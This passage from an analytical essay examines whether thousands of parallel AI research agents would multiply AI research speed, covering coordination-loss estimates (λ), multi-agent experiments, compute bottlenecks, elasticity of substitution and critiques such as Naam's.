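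*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that four agents working in parallel without communicating brought no gain on the nanochat task but raised the average best score by 21% on a programming contest problem. An estimate of λ from one task may therefore poorly predict its value on another.

### From small teams to thousands

These experiments all used fewer than ten agents, and a small error in λ produces a large error when forecasters apply it to much larger teams. If the effort of the 64 agents in the invented example had been 5 instead of 8.5, the fitted λ would be 0.43, and ten thousand agents would be worth about 50. If it had been 14, the fitted λ would be 0.59, and ten thousand agents would be worth about 230.

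This calculation assumes that the line stays straight for larger teams, which a test with small teams can't establish. Duplication barely affects ten agents choosing from hundreds of ideas, and they may spend too little time on pairwise communication for the effect to be noticeable. Simulations like Chai's can suggest where the line might bend, but only experiments with large teams can confirm it.

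Benchmarks with a maximum score cause a different error. As scores approach the maximum, a large increase in effort produces only a small increase in score. Converting scores to effort corrects for this in principle, but chance variation in the scores then produces large changes in the effort estimate. In the Kaggle experiment, the single agent's score at 72 hours had a standard error of 3.8 points. At the rate it was improving, the agent would have needed about another 60 hours to gain that much.

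The equation that Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted to their results shows how uncertain the conversion can be. For N agents working for t hours, the score is

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = a · log(ct + 1) · log(bN + 1)

The equation's constants a, b and c come from the data, and its predicted score approaches 100 for very large teams or very long runs. It fits the measured scores closely, with an R² of 0.98. But setting the score of one agent equal to that of four gives a λ of 1.2 for a three-hour run and 2.1 for a 24-hour run. The second figure depends on the equation's prediction that one agent would take about 19 days to match the team, although no run lasted more than three days.

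A score without a fixed maximum, such as training speed, avoids part of this problem. But improvements still become harder to find, so researchers need a long reference run with either kind of score.

### What the harness and the chips contribute

An experiment of this kind measures agents together with their harness. A poor harness may allow repeated work that a better one would prevent, which would make the estimate of λ too low.

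*AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared several ways of organising agents that write fast code for chips. Teams that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced code that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than code from independent agents. They also beat teams that shared experience but had no specialised roles, by 1.3% to 33.9%, so the roles mattered as well as the sharing. In Gao and colleagues' experiment on nanochat, nine agents that could not see one another's results achieved less than three quarters of the full team's improvement.

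The single agent also needs a good harness, or the estimate of λ will be too high. Cursor suggests that single agents drift on long tasks, neglecting either the goal or the immediate work. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, even a team that communicated gained only 1.4% when each of its agents continued the same session for 30 more proposals. On one task, a team whose agents periodically forgot their earlier sessions finished 15% above four agents that simply worked in parallel. The single agent in the reference run should also be able to start afresh.

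The number of chips can distort the estimate of λ in either direction. If researchers add agents but no chips, the agents wait for experiments and λ looks too low. If they add a chip with every agent, λ looks too high, because a single agent could have made some of the same gain with the extra chips.

SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on rented chips, tested one agent with 16 chips on the Autoresearch task. Planning an experiment took the agent about 30 seconds and running it took five minutes, so one agent could plan about ten experiments while one ran. The first few extra agents might therefore add very little beyond what extra chips alone would.

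Extra chips don't shorten the planning, however. When Gao and colleagues gave their nine agents two chips instead of one, the time per experiment fell by a factor of 1.52, and with four chips by a factor of 2.18. Amdahl's law predicts roughly these speedups if the agents can divide about 70% of the work among the chips. In that case, no number of chips would make them much more than three times as fast.

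A better experiment would vary agents and chips separately. For example, researchers could compare 16 agents on 16 chips with one agent on 16 chips and 16 agents on one chip. They could also record how much of the time the equipment is in use, as *ENPIRE* (2026) does for agents that train robots. Idle equipment would suggest that the agents were too slow at planning. If the equipment was always busy but progress was slow, the agents might be short of chips or repeating one another's experiments.

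### Longer tasks and newer models

Short experiments may make teams look worse than they are, because agents need time to get organised. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared eight agents with a single agent at equal total chip-hours, the eight were slightly behind at first, but they led by 3.1 points after 24 chip-hours and by 7.5 after 144.

Real research projects can last for months, though, and some losses take time to appear. Agents that work together for a day have little time to build on one another's mistakes or fill a shared codebase with conflicting designs. A λ estimated from a one-day test could therefore be too low or too high for a year-long project.

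λ may also fall as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that stronger single agents gain less from a team. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, apparently a later version of their study, a threshold based on the single agent's performance correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of test cases on two software benchmarks. On harder problems, however, a strong agent might benefit from help again.

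Hambardzumyan and colleagues are more optimistic that results carry over between models. They suggest that b, the number in their equation that determines the effect of team size, depends on the harness and not the model. To test this, they kept the value of b from Gemini 3.0 Pro and estimated a and c from runs with one and two Gemini 3.1 Pro agents. The equation then predicted the scores of eight Gemini 3.1 Pro agents with a typical error of 3.6 points.

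But λ can vary even when b is constant. For four agents working for 24 hours, the equation implies a λ of 2.1 with the older model and 1.3 with the newer one. Both values are implausibly high, for the same reasons as in the single-agent runs, but the difference shows that λ can change considerably between model versions. Training for teamwork could raise λ, since agents that learn what to share with their teammates should waste less of one another's time.

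## Does multiplying researchers multiply research speed?

The claim that thousands of AI researchers would make research many times faster depends on four premises:

1. A company can run thousands of copies of a model that does research as well as its own staff.
2. Research divides into enough parts for all the copies to work at once.
3. Coordination losses leave most of the added labour useful.
4. Experiment compute and other inputs do not hold the work back.

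Therefore, research goes many times faster.

The conclusion can hold despite heavy coordination losses. If λ is 0.5, 1,000 copies do the work of about 32. That wastes 97% of the labour, but research still goes about 32 times as fast if nothing else holds it back. A shortage of experiment compute is a bigger threat to the conclusion, because it can slow research however well the copies work together.

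### Can a company run thousands of capable copies?

Companies can run many research agents at once. OpenAI had about 10,000 working simultaneously on the Navier–Stokes equations, and they found a proof. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its researchers use agents, announces an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

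It is harder to show that a copy can do a researcher's whole job. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks mostly test narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. In OpenAI's own data, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old pace, research can't go more than ten times as fast.

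That share will probably shrink. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a workshop of researchers and forecasters, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) write that each new generation of models has taken over tasks that used to need people. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. In that case, research might still speed up a great deal while people remain central to it.

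The workshop's participants disagreed about which of these to expect. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance, because people who expect fast progress can treat any weakness as the next thing to be fixed, while those who expect slow progress can reply that the tasks automated so far were the easy ones.

### Does research divide into enough parts?

Large AI companies already do research in parallel, with thousands of people working on separate projects. Agents have divided work further when the parts are clear. For example, they split Fermat's Last Theorem into 30,000 smaller theorems.

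People who doubt that multiplying researchers multiplies research speed see research as a long sequence in which each discovery makes the next one possible, while those who accept it see many ways around any slow step. Chai's simulation, an early attempt to test this, implies that no team could finish one search for a training recipe much more than 30 times as fast as a single agent.

However, a company can run many such searches at once, on training data, model design and other areas. Suppose 100 independent projects each make training 1% more efficient. If the gains multiply, training becomes 2.7 times as efficient (1.01¹⁰⁰) in the time that one project takes. The total gain is much smaller if many of the projects remove the same waste in different ways.

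There is probably enough work to keep thousands of copies of an agent busy. But separate projects broaden the research without shortening the longest chain of experiments that must be done in order. If the next large advance depends on 20 experiments in a row, another thousand projects will help only if one of them happens to find a shorter route.

### Three imaginary companies

Measurements of λ support the premise that much of the added labour would be useful, at least for small teams. Ord's range for agents is about the same as the values forecasters assume for people. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* addresses the question with a thought experiment about three companies with the same total computing power.

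| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to leading AI companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chip-years in total | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

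NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI takes over its research. It has 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, so each does 50 years of work in one year.

The argument compares NormalCorp with SlowCorp, which has a fifth as many staff, a fiftieth of the time, and no one above average. The author guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire output in at most a tenth of its year. If losing that much labour makes research at least ten times slower, gaining a similar amount should make it about ten times faster. The author's lower estimate for AutomatedCorp is therefore a speed-up of about 10 times, and the best guess is about 20.

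The workforce grows by a larger factor in the second step than in the first, to allow for coordination losses that grow with size. Going from 800 to 4,000 people with a λ of 0.7 multiplies research effort by 3.1. Going from 4,000 to 200,000 with a λ of 0.3 multiplies it by 3.2.

Adding labour could still help less than removing it hurts. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its crop, but a hundred times the water would hardly improve the harvest. The author replies that nobody knows whether human researchers are close to the point where more labour adds little. Researchers on a planet where everyone thinks 50 times as slowly could make the same objection about their own companies, and they would be wrong if NormalCorp is much faster than SlowCorp. This is a good reason not to assume that today's laboratories are near that limit, but it doesn't show that they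 are far from it.

Critics have also objected that 1,000 AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times each, and that managing them and combining their results would get harder as the number of groups grew. One of these critics still expected about a tenfold speed-up. The objection is important because the thought experiment explicitly assumes that AI researchers have overcome their lack of variety, while models still repeat themselves a great deal when they generate ideas or choose projects.

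With a severe penalty for working in parallel, such as a λ of 0.4, having 50 times as many researchers is worth about as much as making the original ones think 5 times as fast. But AutomatedCorp's researchers also think 50 times as fast and are better at their jobs.

This is a good defence of the estimate, but it attributes most of the gain to faster thinking rather than parallel work. Forethought assumes that half of software progress depends on experiment compute. By a rough calculation on that assumption, thinking 50 times as fast would speed up progress by √50, or 7.1 times. Having 50 times as many researchers, with a λ of 0.3, would multiply that by √3.2, or 1.8, for a total speed-up of about 13 times before any gain from better judgement. Without the faster thinking, AutomatedCorp's 200,000 researchers would make progress less than twice as fast as NormalCorp.

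Parallel work may account for a little more than this, since the 50-fold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock and an allowance for AIs sharing information more easily than people.

### Do more agents solve harder problems?

Naam, a futurist and novelist, accepts that agents working in parallel can solve many problems sooner. In October 2026 he argued that they add much less "intelligence", by which he means the ability to solve harder problems.

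Naam compares the results of multi-agent experiments with the gains that models of an intelligence explosion assume. He scales the curves so that each one's gain from one to ten agents equals one unit, plots them up to 100 agents, and extends them to a billion. The experimental curves flatten early, and at a billion agents they are orders of magnitude below the assumed ones. He concludes that even billions of copies of today's models would struggle to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless agents become much better at working in parallel. He acknowledges having less experimental data than he would like.

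Several experiments fit his description. Increasing the number of identical voters from 2 to 16 raised accuracy on school maths by only about three points, and doubling the number of agents from four to eight made almost no difference in Kaggle competitions. But communicating agents solved puzzles that no single agent could, and in most of the tests by Wang and colleagues, teams of ten did better than the best of ten separate agents.

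Comparing scores with forecasters' assumptions can also mislead, because λ describes effort, and a small improvement in score can take a lot of effort. If Naam's experimental curves show scores, some of the gap reflects how hard the problems are, and a single agent with more time would also have made slow progress.

Naam's distinction matters less if the claim is only about speed. A laboratory that does a year's work in a month has accelerated research, even if it would eventually have solved the same problems anyway. His argument is more damaging to forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because an explosion may require ideas that today's models would never reach.

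But according to Clark, Ord's results suggest that teams of agents make such an explosion more likely, because their losses are no worse than those of human teams. Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay on his blog, finds its argument interesting but isn't sure how much it matters while individual models are improving so quickly.

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, argue that general intelligence may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. They note that major transitions in the history of life, from multicellular organisms to human culture, were highly social. These precedents suggest that groups can acquire abilities their members lack, but we can't tell from them how much the millionth copy of a model would contribute. Human cultures also benefited from differences among their members.

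Teamwork is only one of Naam's reasons for doubting runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) also estimates that the feedback from AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### 124 times the tokens and 1.6 times the experiments

According to Naam, token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. These figures seem to come from OpenAI's September report, but its text contains neither number, so Naam presumably calculated them from the charts.

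The figure of 124 is so large partly because agents did very little at the start. *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (박정환, 2026) lists the median researcher's daily use as $0 in the first week of January and $601 in mid-August. Willison also describes a chart showing use near zero through February. Growth from zero has no finite ratio, so the figure must use an average or a later starting point.

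Tokens also made up only part of the labour, since people were doing research too. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. If running time had grown in proportion to tokens, the agents would have started at 3.1/124, or 0.025 workdays. Adding one human workday to each figure gives

(1 + 3.1) / (1 + 0.025) = 4.0

Total labour therefore rose about fourfold, if an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a person's. For experiments to rise 1.6-fold, the exponent on labour must be log 1.6 / log 4, or 0.34. Measuring labour by tokens alone would give 0.10. Neither figure is a proper estimate of λ, because OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly and may have caused some of the increase in experiments.

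An hour of an agent's time may well be worth less than an hour of a person's. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 3.1 workdays as days of "research output", but OpenAI measured only how long the agents ran. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that this time includes retrying failed work, monitoring jobs and exploring approaches that researchers later abandon.

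There are several other possible reasons why experiments rose so much less than tokens:

- Chips may have been scarce. Agents can prepare more experiments than the company has room to run.
- People may have been the constraint, since they still chose the priorities and often had to step in.
- Agents used many tokens on work that doesn't add to the count of experiments, such as fixing infrastructure and answering technical questions.
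- Each experiment may have become larger or more informative. A count treats a five-minute test and a week-long training run as equal.
- OpenAI counts experiments per "active experimenter", while "researcher" covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and infrastructure staff. If agents enabled more people to run experiments, the total rose by more than 1.6 times.

Coordination losses among agents could also explain part of the gap, but they can't be separated from the other causes in these figures. The number of experiments is itself only an intermediate measure of progress towards better models. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks an index of model capability as well as code and experiments. The index measures that progress more directly, although it would also rise if the company bought more chips.

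### Can research labour replace experiment compute?

AI laboratories spend most of their computing budget on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. If the number of researchers grows much faster than the number of chips, each researcher has fewer chips for experiments. For example, a hypothetical company called NormalCorp has 2,500 chips per researcher, compared with one at the hypothetical AutomatedCorp.

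The researchers Forethought interviewed thought extra labour could make up for some of this. AI researchers could design better experiments, choose projects more carefully, run smaller tests and concentrate on improvements that don't need large training runs. The interviewees' rough estimates of the speed-up from 900 times the labour ranged from 2 to 20 times.

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (here no longer a standard deviation). If K is experiment compute and L is useful research labour, both relative to their present levels and equally important, research effort is

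E = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing compute and raise effort without limit. When σ is below 1, each input needs the other, and effort has a ceiling for any fixed amount of compute. At exactly 1, the formula becomes E = √(KL). The table shows what happens if useful labour rises 1,000-fold, after any coordination losses, while compute stays the same.

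| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 (labour can't replace compute at all) | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 330 times |

In 2025, economists tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of chips and staff. Under that assumption, a company should buy about σ% more compute per researcher when the price of compute falls by 1% relative to wages.

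Two ways of measuring compute gave very different estimates of σ from the same data. Measuring it by the number of calculations it could perform gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.68. Measuring it by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.30. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the second estimate is consistent with zero.

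The difference comes from the growth of the models. Calculations became much cheaper, and companies bought far more of them per researcher, as they would if compute could easily replace staff. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive. Companies didn't respond by using more researchers and running fewer such experiments, which suggests that neither can easily replace the other.

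The economists favoured the second version and concluded that compute could be a serious bottleneck, though they didn't put much weight on either number. They had data on only four companies and had to guess many of the values. They also assumed that the ratio of research compute to training compute had always been the same as at OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

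The choice between the two depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Epoch AI notes that some innovations, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, bring larger gains at larger scale. A small test could therefore miss their value. In a discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a critic asked whether researchers could have developed tool use or reasoning models through any number of experiments on models the size of 2019's GPT-2. Models that small might be too weak to show whether the methods worked.

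The author suggested that a company short of compute could build smaller models. It might aim for a final training run of 10²⁵ calculations, about a thousandth of what it could otherwise run, and do many experiments near that size. This would sacrifice a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which the company would make up in about five months at ten times the usual pace. The critic agreed that this strategy was plausible. It would fail if the methods the company needs appear only in larger models.

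*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that existing estimates rest on weak data and misspecified models, and that targeted experiments are the best way forward. Tests that vary the number of agents and the number of chips separately could measure σ and λ together. The tests would have to include large models, since they would otherwise leave out the experiments that matter most.

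### Speed-ups for different values of λ

The table combines the parallelism penalty with a limit on compute. It compares 1,000 or 10,000 copies with a single copy thinking at the same speed. In the columns without a limit, experiment compute grows as fast as useful labour. In the others, it stays fixed and σ is 1, so the speed-up is the square root of the speed-up without a limit.

| λ | 1,000 copies, no limit | 1,000 copies, fixed compute | 10,000 copies, no limit | 10,000 copies, fixed compute |
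|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 16 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 4.0 | 40 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 5.6 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 63 | 7.9 | 251 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 126 | 11 | 631 | 25 |
| 1 (no penalty) | 1,000 | 32 | 10,000 | 100 |

If σ were 0.5, every speed-up with fixed compute would be between 1.8 and 2.0, and better coordination would make almost no difference. All the figures are also based on a constant λ and no limit on useful parallel work.

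A company that already employs many researchers would gain much less from the same number of copies. If NormalCorp added 10,000 copies to its staff of 4,000, its workforce would be 3.5 times as large. With a λ of 0.5, its research would go 1.9 times as fast without a compute limit and 1.4 times as fast with fixed compute. To multiply its workforce by 1,000, it would need about four million copies.
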